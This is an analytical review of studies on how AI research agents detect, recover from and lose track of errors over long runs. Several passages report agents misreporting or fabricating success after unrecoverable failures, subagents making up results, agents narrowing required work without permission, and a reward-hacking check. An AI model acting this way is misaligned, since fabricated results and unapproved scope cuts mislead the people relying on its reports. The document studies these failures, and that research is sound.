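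Agents were good at checking whether numbers matched the saved outputs. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files, and when they recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. They were much worse at interpreting the numbers. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a self-improving system's performance, a mistake that rerunning the analysis would have reproduced.

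Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. This finding is weaker than it sounds because it rests on ratings by two Gemini models that read only the text, and all 21 text-only judging setups tested in the study failed a simple check with scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

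### What makes a check independent

A check is independent of the work if whatever caused an error in the work does not also hide that error from the check. The completion checker in Fable 5's study was not independent because it got its list from the faulty launcher. There are several ways to separate a check from the work, and each removes a different shared cause.

A new copy of the model with a fresh context has not read the agent's earlier reasoning, so it can't follow the errors recorded there, as happened in Sinha and colleagues' running totals. But it has the same knowledge and tendencies as the agent. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' test were fresh copies, and they were still overconfident.

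GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 percentage points higher than other models' solutions. A reviewer from another model family would avoid this self-preference, but Gemini also favoured GPT's solutions, by 19 points, and every combination of author and reviewer was overconfident. Different models can also make the same mistake. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before any work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for problems, the models agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Torres reports that a team in a protein design competition found that a separate reviewing agent helped but could still be wrong, because the agents shared assumptions.

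Running the code gives the reviewer evidence that does not depend on how the author described the work. It is probably the most useful addition to a review of agents' papers, because many of their errors are mismatches between the text and the code or logs. It cannot reveal an error that the text and the code share.

A reviewer that starts from the original plan can notice missing work. For this to be useful, the plan must exist before the results, and the agent must not be able to change it afterwards. A harness can require the agent's work to pass a comparison with the plan before the agent writes the paper.

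The deduplication study shows how these checks differ:

| Check | Error it could catch | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy reads the paper | The paper compares one model's best score with the other's final score, and says so | The script deletes unrelated articles |
| Another model reads the code | The script compares only opening lines | Both models overlook the effect of repeated training text |
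| A reviewer reruns the code | The paper reports an average over three runs, but the code does only one | The script deletes the same articles again |
| A reviewer compares the work with the plan | The agent never tested the models on science questions | The plan relies on a misreading of earlier research |

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a research agent whose work goes to a reviewer from another model family. The reviewer reruns the study from its records before the agent revises the paper. All five runs of the final system produced a paper whose results others could recompute. External AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a scientific workshop, but they read only the text, so their ratings don't measure how many errors the reruns caught or missed. To measure that, someone would have to plant errors in finished studies and count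 how many the reviewer finds and how often it objects to sound studies.

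## What do agents do once they know something is wrong?

If the agent in the deduplication study reads some of the deleted documents and finds unrelated articles among them, it still has to work out that the shared header caused the deletions, fix the script, retrain the model and replace every number that came from the old run. If the fault is in the design, such as an unfair comparison between the two models, changing the code won't help. The agent must plan a different experiment or give up the approach and return to an earlier choice, which researchers call backtracking. Agents often recover from faults in the code but seldom from faults in the design.

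### Repairs within a single task

*When to Intervene?* (2026) found that on short tasks, agents recovered from a substantial share of local errors without outside help, with a median recovery time of two steps. Some recoveries took much longer, particularly on web tasks, because agents did not always fix an error as soon as they recognised it.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) traced errors through 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents, 610 of which succeeded. The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Error signals, such as a failed command, appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, whereas they did so before the run became unrecoverable in 37% of the failed ones.

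That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A run counted as unrecoverable from the point after which the agent never got back on track, and that point came a median of one step after the decisive error. The first visible sign of trouble usually came even later, so in many failed runs the agent had little to respond to before the run became unrecoverable.

What agents did after that point is more informative:

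| Main activity after the run became unrecoverable | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Running checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem knew something was wrong but misjudged the cause. A similar misjudgement started the trouble in one run. The agent tried to create a shared directory using sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, but the program was missing. The agent misread the resulting error as a lack of permission and created the directory somewhere else.

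As in *MLR-Bench*, fabrication tended to follow failure. It appeared in 26% of the failed runs, sometimes alongside other behaviour, and 84% of it began once the run had become unrecoverable.

Finding the cause is harder in research, because a poor result could come from a bug, a weak experiment or a false hypothesis. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a research agent called SAGE that considers several possible causes of a failed experiment before trying to fix it. SAGE recovered on 11 of 12 topics, compared with 5 for a baseline that reflected on the failure without this procedure. A topic counted as recovered if its experiment eventually produced measurements, whether or not they were correct.

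An agent can also fix a bug and then misinterpret the corrected results. In one run from *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 was mapping the conditions under which a theory of laser beams in plasma holds. It tested whether the map depended on one modelling choice and found that none of the 136 conditions changed category under an alternative. It then noticed that a bug had left the columns for the alternative empty. With the bug fixed, 107 of the 136 changed. The agent attributed the changes to a separate rescaling of the alternative, but Lee and colleagues found that its code used one fixed scale for both.

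### Starting from a failed attempt

One way to measure recovery directly is to start an agent in the middle of a failure. Letta, a company that builds agents, did this in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). It had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt command-line tasks and kept the runs that failed. Stronger models then took over with the computer as the weak model had left it. They solved 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark from a clean start.

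Part of this drop may come from the choice of tasks, since keeping only those GPT-4o mini failed removes the easiest ones. Comparing the failed states with each other avoids this problem. Models did best when they received only the computer as the failed attempt had left it, worse when they also received a summary of the earlier commands, and worst when they received the full history. The record of the failed attempt made recovery harder, much as a history of wrong answers lowered accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task.

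The models also ranked differently in recovery than from a clean start. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score from a clean start (34.8%) but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 scored 20.2% from a clean start and came first in recovery. The paper *Recovery-Bench* treats an agent's ability to recover from a bad history as distinct from its performance from a clean start. Five models from 2025 are too few to establish how separate the two abilities are.

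*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) uses a more detailed method, which freezes one failed state and tries several responses from it, such as retrying, replanning or switching strategy, running each one repeatedly. It also shows that a measure of agreement taken from Recovery-Bench cannot distinguish successful recovery from shared failure, though this does not affect the success rates above.

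Starting over does not always let an agent finish its task. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 dead ends of a bolt-unscrewing puzzle and varied how much information it had about its situation. The researchers also restarted failed attempts with the earlier attempt erased, kept or summarised. Each form of help changed the behaviour it targeted far more than it changed how often the agent finished the puzzle. According to the paper, recovery resets the puzzle but does not change the agent's plan.

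### Two unpublished research questions

Puzzles and command-line tasks have a known goal state. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied recovery on tasks where nobody could give the agent a goal state. They used what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

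Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The first, which they call Personas, is about whether changes to a language model's weights (the numbers set in training) can be used to measure and control its personality traits. The second, TabPFN, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, and the alarm could not use the correct answers.

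Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each agent had $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits, its own virtual machine and full internet access. It could delegate work to subagents (other copies of the model), check its remaining budgets at any time and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The researchers intervened three times, to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. They never gave advice on the research question.

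The graders rejected both papers. Personas scored 2 out of 6 and TabPFN scored 1, the lowest possible. David Africa, who reviewed Personas, called the experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed TabPFN, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. In a survey beforehand, twelve of the project's collaborators had given a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

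The agents nevertheless handled the engineering well. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Later, when a repeat of its experiments on a second model seemed to reverse its main finding, it spot-checked the statistics and found an error. The agents had also been told to double-check their subagents' work, and they caught all five cases in which a subagent had misreported or made up a result.

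The Personas agent overturned its own main claim. After an AI reviewer rejected its draft, it compared its method with a rival given the same training budget and found that its advantage disappeared. These agents could detect serious errors, accept unwelcome results and correct what they had written.

### How the agents answered their own reviewers

One of the AI reviewers was a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews also raised many of the human experts' main objections:

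| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The agent seems to have picked its five main traits by hand | The traits are hand-picked and make "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | The measure of each trait may be circular | It is unclear how a fixed word list can measure verbosity rather than topic |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals do not show that none can work | The failure of six hand-designed statistics does not rule out an advantage |
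| TabPFN | The paper makes no original positive contribution | The work is weak and largely confirms what people already expected |

When the agents found a problem, they narrowed their claims and added caveats. They also reran experiments and added robustness checks, but never abandoned an approach and started again. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist, and took the paper through ten rounds of review without changing direction.

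Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations thoroughly but still gave it the lowest score. Caveats help readers avoid trusting a conclusion too far, but they don't supply the evidence that a better experiment would have produced.

The quality of the self-reviews is uncertain because both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The self-reviews were also too lenient, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers the experts rejected outright. The overlap in specific criticisms is better evidence that the reviewer identified real faults.

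In the chain model, this is a case of high d and low r. An agent that notices 90% of its errors but repairs only a tenth of those can work just 10% longer than one that never checks. Under the strong version of the detection view, an outside alarm should have let the agents finish, and the self-reviews resemble such an alarm. But the reviews were not a clean test of that view, because they came after the agent had written a draft, not when each fault arose. Designing a better study may also have been beyond the agents' ability.

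### Misreporting was not the main problem

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting work to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents began with attractive claims and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, but the agents did not conceal what they had done.

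This counts against fabrication as the general explanation for weak research by agents. However, none of the same model's papers passed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. In that check, Lee and colleagues counted a careless mismatch as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made the story better, which a copying mistake would not necessarily do. Their finding therefore does not show that every number in the two papers was right.

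### How much two questions can show

To test whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Most of them recurred. Sol tried many hypotheses with experiments too small to settle them and made no novel contribution. As before, the AI reviewer rejected the agent's drafts, and the agent openly reported a negative finding. Sol improved on the first run in one respect by finding and using a dataset that had changed in the real world, whereas Opus had mostly relied on artificial changes.

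The evidence still comes from five runs on two questions, and two of the runs were pilots without reasoning. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the design and the reading of the logs. The team published the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by team members in AI as Normal Technology, calls the findings tentative.

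The selection of models also limits the study. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research, and developers have since released stronger models.

### Known shortfalls in *Into the Unknown*

Lee and colleagues found similar behaviour on a wider range of questions. Besides lenient self-verification, they looked for two other patterns in the 64 trajectories they read. In 34, the agent showed insufficient backtracking: it recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution. In 21, it showed self-directed scope reduction: without permission, it replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal.

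GPT-5.6 Sol backtracked too little when its task was to develop a better way of describing atoms' surroundings for simulations of metals. The new method beat the existing one when Sol held back a fifth of the data for testing, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve it, Sol acknowledged that the method also missed the target for learning from less data and performed worse on all three additional metals. Sol then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its experimental records were complete.

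Sol was honest in reporting the shortfalls, and a negative result can be a valid scientific finding. Lee and colleagues object that Sol stopped pursuing objectives the scientist had set. But every researcher has to stop at some point, and deciding when that is premature is partly a matter of judgement. Three of the study's researchers checked 192 labels that Claude Opus 5 had proposed for the three patterns, and initially disagreed on 36.

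Agents can also have a reasonable motive for reducing scope. Fable 5 cut the number of colour images in one experiment from 40 to 20 after finding that its machine had 61 gigabytes of memory instead of the 128 it had planned for. It recorded that it had never launched the larger run, and later wrote that it had completed every item it attempted.

The two patterns were much more common in some agents than in others. These counts come from Lee and colleagues' list of cases:

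| Agent | Trajectories read | Insufficient backtracking | Scope reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Sol showed the pattern in only one other run, so this example is unusual for it. Opus 4.8, the model that failed to change course in the shadow evaluations, showed it in eight of ten runs. Lee and colleagues describe the sample as covering all nine agents, but the list contains no runs by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the two with the highest scores, so it is unknown whether those models backtrack better.

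### Why agents seldom change course

Agents may misjudge how much they can still do. Both Opus runs ended with more than half the model credits unspent, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models trained on human writing are poor at estimating how much an agent can do in an hour.

But a larger budget would probably not have been enough. Sol made the opposite mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused, yet its paper had much the same faults. In *Into the Unknown*, agents stopped short of their targets even though they had no time limit.

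Early commitment explains more of what happened. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, when its first option gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent dismissed its ideas after small tests on artificial data. Kirgis and colleagues had seen this problem in pilot runs and told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but the agents still committed early. They also lost track of other instructions as the runs went on, which is a coherence problem.

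Early commitment matters more on some tasks than on others. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traced failed runs of search agents to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, about 78% of the failures began with the choice of search direction. On GAIA, a more general set of questions for AI assistants, about 6% did. Open-ended research is probably closer to BrowseComp, since the agent has to choose a direction before it knows which ones are promising.

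The agents seem to have stayed on course after so many rejections because they misjudged which faults mattered. Early commitment alone cannot explain their persistence. The self-reviews listed fatal problems, such as the hand-picked data, alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Both agents also relied too heavily on the one external AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports, although the other reviewers were far more critical.

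Alternatively, the agents may have understood the criticism but had no better idea. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about this. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents had settled on a view that new evidence could not change. The test's design also played a part. It required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed, so a negative result was the easiest honest paper to write.

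The extra day provides a little evidence on this point. When the agents first stopped, they described in their completion reports what they would do with more time, so they had not run out of things to try. During the extra day, the Personas agent spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded the result and ended the project.

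## Is losing the thread over long runs still a limit of its own?

An agent can also go wrong because it has lost track of its earlier decisions. Kirgis and colleagues reported that agents in the shadow evaluations broke explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. An agent that exceeds a page limit may have forgotten it, or may remember it but never count the pages. More memory would help in the first case and better checking in the second. According to the strong version of the detection view, only the second kind of failure still matters.

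### How forgetting differs from failing to check

A language model works only from the text in its context window, which has a fixed maximum length. Over a long run, commands, program output and notes fill the window, and the harness replaces the older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out a decision, the agent can recover it only from a file. The strongest argument for treating coherence as a separate limit is that these losses build up as the run gets longer, even if every step is easy and the agent checks each one against everything it can see.

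Suppose the agent in the deduplication study decides on the first day that both models must train on each document equally often. On the third day, after the harness has summarised the early work, the agent trains one more model with the default number of steps. It rereads its code and finds no bug, because the code does what the agent now intends.

The same mistake can have either cause, but the two causes respond differently to simple tests:

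| Mistake | Evidence of lost coherence | Evidence of a failure to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent contradicts an earlier decision | It stops doing so when someone restores the decision to its context, without mentioning an error | The decision is still in its context, but it never compares its work with it |
| The agent drifts from the plan | When asked for the plan, it gives a changed or shortened version | It states the plan correctly and wrongly believes it has followed it |
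| The agent makes more mistakes as its context fills | A fresh copy with the same files and a short summary gets the step right | The fresh copy makes the same mistake |

These tests do not cover cases where an agent remembers the plan but departs from it on purpose. They also do not cover cases where a long record lowers accuracy because it contains the model's own errors, as in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task.

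Defenders of the detection view can reply that an agent that regularly compared its work with a saved plan would catch most of these mistakes, so forgetting is just one more source of errors. But the chain model assumes a constant error rate, and an agent that gradually loses track makes errors more often as it goes. Suppose its error rate starts at 1% per step and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each step. Without checking, its 50% length is about 54 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 1%. If it notices 90% of its errors and repairs 90% of those, the length is about 188 steps instead of 364. Removing 99% of its errors would let it work about 20 times as long as it could without checking, compared with 100 times at a constant error rate.

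### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report both kinds of failure in four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revisions and outline. Claude Code wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper. The agents shared their work through files in a common folder.

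Three attempts failed, one while running the experiments and two at the evaluation stage. The Agents4Science conference accepted the fourth paper, along with 47 others from 254 valid submissions. Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring failure modes:

- falling back on outdated defaults from training data
- drifting from the planned implementation
- losing memory and context over long tasks
- declaring success despite obvious failure
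- lacking knowledge of the field
- designing experiments with poor scientific judgement

The memory problems were often mundane. The coding agent made up training settings instead of looking them up in the plan, and it misremembered how its earlier functions worked. When outlining a paper, the system relied on recent files and did not reopen the original idea and hypotheses, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation. Trehan and Chopra kept the settings in one file, mentioned that file in every prompt, and had Claude Code log each session. This helped, although the agent still ignored some written instructions and the growing number of files became a problem too.

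The false claims of success had a different cause. The evaluating agent read the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs, so it missed failures that the coding agent had glossed over. In one case the system went on to test its hypotheses even though its baseline had scored 95% below established results, a problem it could have noticed without any memory of earlier work.

Trehan and Chopra list memory as a main problem only for the attempt that succeeded. Drift was a main problem in all three failures, and forgetting does not seem to have caused it in at least one of them. In that attempt, the agent was supposed to combine two existing methods for planning ahead in a simulated world. When its training run hit a time limit after 1% of the steps, the agent rewrote the script around a simpler, more familiar method, which it called "vastly more efficient". Because the agent was reacting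 to the time limit, a reminder of the plan might not have stopped it.

Four attempts with 2025 models cannot show how common each failure is. Trehan and Chopra observed the failures without counting them, ran no controlled comparisons, and ended most of the failed experiments themselves.

### Longer runs and weaker papers

If agents lose the thread as they work, longer runs should tend to produce worse papers. Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* using Somers' D, a statistic that compares submissions in pairs:

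D = (pairs in which the longer run scored higher − pairs in which it scored lower) / (all pairs with different run lengths)

D is 1 if the longer run always scores higher, −1 if it always scores lower, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. Lee and colleagues first compared different agents on the same paper (36 pairs per paper) and averaged D over the 15 papers. They then compared each agent's runs on different papers and averaged D over the nine agents. The scientific criteria here cover completeness and sufficiency, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

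| Comparison | Integrity criteria met | Scientific criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Different agents, same paper, by hours | −0.313 (−0.446 to −0.167) | −0.324 (−0.454 to −0.191) |
| Same agent, different papers, by hours | −0.023 (−0.201 to 0.181) | −0.056 (−0.261 to 0.136) |
| Same agent, different papers, by steps | 0.016 (−0.151 to 0.183) | 0.008 (−0.169 to 0.194) |

Ignoring ties, a D of −0.324 means the longer run scored lower in about 66% of pairs. When the same agent did both runs, the figure was about 53%, close to an even split.

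As with integrity, the slow agents were mostly the weak ones:

| Agent | Median hours | Scientific criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9 | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.8 | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.3 | 80.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6 | 52.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7.0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5 | 66.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 13.9 | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.5 | 51.8% |

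In 29 of the 36 pairs of agents in this table, the slower agent met fewer criteria, which gives a D of −0.61. A comparison across agents would therefore be negative even if no agent got worse with time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's papers may be weak because it is a weaker model, and they might have been just as weak after two hours.

The regression that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used to control for agents and tasks shows how large an effect of run length remains possible. The score is the share of integrity criteria that each paper met:

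score = β₀ + β₁ · log(hours) + agent effect + task effect + error

The agent effect allows each agent its own typical score, and the task effect does the same for each research question. Without them, β₁ is −5.21. With natural logarithms, this means that a run twice as long scores 3.6 percentage points lower on average. Adding the agent effects alone shrinks β₁ to −0.33. With both, it is −0.61 (p = 0.59), or 0.4 points lower per doubling, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 points lower to 1.1 points higher. A steep loss of integrity over time is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The regression does not cover the scientific criteria.

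Neither analysis shows what would happen if someone made an agent work longer, because the agents decided when to stop. An agent might spend more time on a harder paper and do as well on it as on an easier one, in which case the extra time helped but the data would show no association. Hours are also a poor measure of how much an agent has to remember, since it may spend many of them waiting for a program to finish. Steps are a better measure, but harnesses count them differently. DeepSeek's median was 261 steps and Kimi's was 4,409.

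### Twelve hours with regular feedback

Agents use extra time when something outside them scores their work. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance, contains 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts would need an estimated 57 hours per task on average. The agent can repeatedly submit its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns scores or diagnoses. Five models each attempted every task three times, working for 12 hours per attempt.

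Average scores rose throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. For every model, the average closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. This is the same logistic curve that METR fits to task length, except that it rises with the agent's working time. A ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.82 hours and a β of 1 reproduce Opus 4.8's published averages to within 0.3 points. With a β of 1, each doubling of working time closes about half the remaining gap to the ceiling at long run times. Going from two hours to four adds 6.6 points, but going from 12 to 24 would add only 1.7.

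These curves cannot show an agent losing the thread, because S(t) averages the best score so far on each task. If an agent forgot its plan in the seventh hour and ruined its work, its curve would flatten instead of falling. The best score also rises by luck when an agent makes many attempts.

To test for luck, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour attempts on 17 tasks, counting only the best of the six. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1. The agent therefore gained more from continuing its earlier work than from starting over every two hours, which would be surprising if it quickly lost track of that work.

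One run shows how an agent can stay on course. GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published gravitational-wave signal from detector data, and the judge scored five components separately. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points, but together they raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. In the fifth hour, the agent used the component scores to find its weakest important component and raised it from 64 to 89. It then left that component alone for the rest of the run and raised another from 47 to 95.

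On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context window of one million tokens than with 200,000, although it could save files in both cases. The gap was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. This is the best evidence against the claim that coherence no longer limits agents, because the version with more memory did better even though both received scores from an outside judge. However, if forgetting steadily accumulated, the gap should have widened over the run, and it did not.

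Reminders had less consistent effects. In another test on 14 tasks, the harness either had the agent set a goal at the start and keep it active, or restarted the agent with an empty context at least every two hours and had it read a progress file. GPT-5.5 scored 42.6 points without help, 43.1 with the goal and 43.4 with the restarts. The older GPT-5.4 scored 26.1, 31.8 and 27.6, but two of the 14 tasks account for about four-fifths of its gain from the goal. Neither model scored lower on average when restarts discarded the conversation and kept the files, so files and notes seem to have preserved most of what these models needed.

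### Long runs without steady progress

Agents did much worse when they had to invent a research method. *ResearchGym* takes five machine-learning papers from 2025, removes each paper's new method from its code and has an agent try to beat the earlier methods. The agent can run the paper's own scoring script at any time. In 15 runs of up to 12 hours, an agent based on GPT-5 beat the best earlier method only once, and it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

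Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, which the paper links to the agent losing track as its context filled. But the curves in *EdgeBench* also flatten by then, because the agents have already made the easier gains. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 of model use, the results did not improve. Either forgetting or a method that was never going to work could explain this.

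The transcripts contain signs of memory trouble. As runs grew longer, agents made more faulty tool calls, and the summaries that replaced older text left out important information. Agents also lost track of which parallel experiments they had tried and which had failed.

Other failures in long runs had nothing to do with memory. One agent, running in Claude Code, was watching the log of a training run that had crashed at 12:57. Over the next eight hours it checked the log at least six times and saw the same timestamp and file size each time. It wrote that the timestamp was stuck, but decided that the output was probably delayed and kept waiting.

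The one winning run also beat the solution from the original paper. In that run, the agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating work. Because the agent both remembered and checked well, its success does not show which mattered more.

### Testing memory and checking separately

These studies can separate the effect of run length from differences between agents, and accumulated experience from lucky repetition. But none of them varied how well an agent could detect its errors, so they cannot show whether an agent forgot earlier results or failed to check its work. Even the context-window comparison is ambiguous, because an agent that can see more of its earlier results can also check new ones more easily.

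A fuller version of the earlier test, which compared notes with an error alarm, could separate them. It would randomly assign three things to runs of the same agent:

- **Length.** Each project consists of 3, 12 or 48 comparisons of the same kind, so a longer project has more steps but no harder ones. The agent cannot stop early.
- **Memory.** Before each step, the harness inserts either an up-to-date list of the goal, the plan and past decisions, or unrelated text of the same length.
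- **Checking.** The researchers use projects whose correct intermediate results they already know. In half of the runs, a program immediately flags any wrong result.

The alarm must indicate only that a result is wrong, because if it repeated the plan, it would also act as a reminder. Similarly, the notes must not warn of errors, because they would then also act as an alarm.

If the strong version of the detection view is right, agents with the alarm should succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, whether or not they have the notes. If coherence is a limit of its own, success should fall as projects get longer even with the alarm, and the notes should reduce the fall. If success falls even with both aids, the most likely explanation is that agents cannot repair the errors they know about.

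Such an experiment is feasible. If an aid raises the success rate at one project length from 50% to 65%, detecting the improvement with 80% probability takes about 170 runs with the aid and 170 without. Every run can test both aids, so 340 runs would be enough to measure the average effect of each. At 12 hours per run, that is about 4,100 hours, compared with roughly 38,000 for *EdgeBench*. Testing whether the notes still help when the alarm is on, which matters most for the strong version, would take twice as many runs. The researchers would also need many different projects, because repeated runs of one task tend to all succeed or all fail.

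## Why do agents last longer when results are easy to check?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest substitute is to compare the same models on tasks that differ in how easily they can check a result. If agents last much longer when checking is easy, missed errors probably limit them on tasks where checking is hard. However, tasks that are easy to check often need fewer new ideas and are easier to divide into parts, which could also explain the difference.

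### Horizons of years

Ryan Greenblatt made this comparison in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Greenblatt counts a task as easy and cheap to verify if an agent can write good tests without much trouble and run them at little cost. It helps most if the agent can also use what fails to improve its program step by step. Writing a replacement for an existing program is a good example, because the agent can give both programs the same input and compare the results. Greenblatt's main forecast covers tasks of this kind that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet.

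Greenblatt expected the 50% time horizon on tasks with easily checked results to reach years to decades by the end of 2026. For the models available in March, it was already somewhere between a month and several years, provided the agent could spend about as much as hiring a human would cost. That was roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had earlier expected a ratio of four, but now thought one well above 100 was plausible.

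Greenblatt's forecast for 90% reliability was much shorter, at hours or days. If the 50% horizon is four working years (8,000 hours) and the 90% horizon is two working days (16 hours), the ratio between them is 500, compared with about 13 on a METR curve with a β of 0.86. Greenblatt's agent would therefore finish some four-year projects and fail some two-day ones, mostly because some tasks are harder for agents than others.

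When results are easy to check, a company can reward the model for correct results during training and measure whether a change to the training helped. During the task, the agent can write tests, fix whatever fails and repeat this for as long as its budget lasts. A bad decision then wastes time but seldom ruins the project. Several agents can also write tests separately, so that one faulty test does less harm.

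On some tasks, the company can grade the result but the agent cannot check its work along the way, so grading helps only with training. If training were the main benefit, agents should do almost as well on these tasks as on fully checkable ones. Greenblatt's impression is that they do much worse, and that performance drops less between these tasks and ones that are hard for anyone to grade. This is the essay's best support for the view that agents last longer because they can detect their own errors, but Greenblatt did not measure it.

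In the chain model, an agent with the same error rate lasts 20 times as long if one-twentieth as many errors go uncorrected. Thorough tests could plausibly achieve this, for example by cutting the share of errors the agent misses or fails to repair from half to one in 40. Greenblatt goes further, arguing that an agent that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes has no limit on task length, so each doubling of the horizon should become easier than the last.

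Greenblatt also tried this on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs matched or beat a commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance and had to remind the agents of their priorities and push them to continue.

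Easy checking does not remove every limit on agents. The same setup did much less on an AI research task that was also easy to check. The agents had to improve something people had already optimised well, and they made between a few days' and slightly over a week's progress. They struggled to find good ideas and choose between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

### Are checkable tasks easier to split up?

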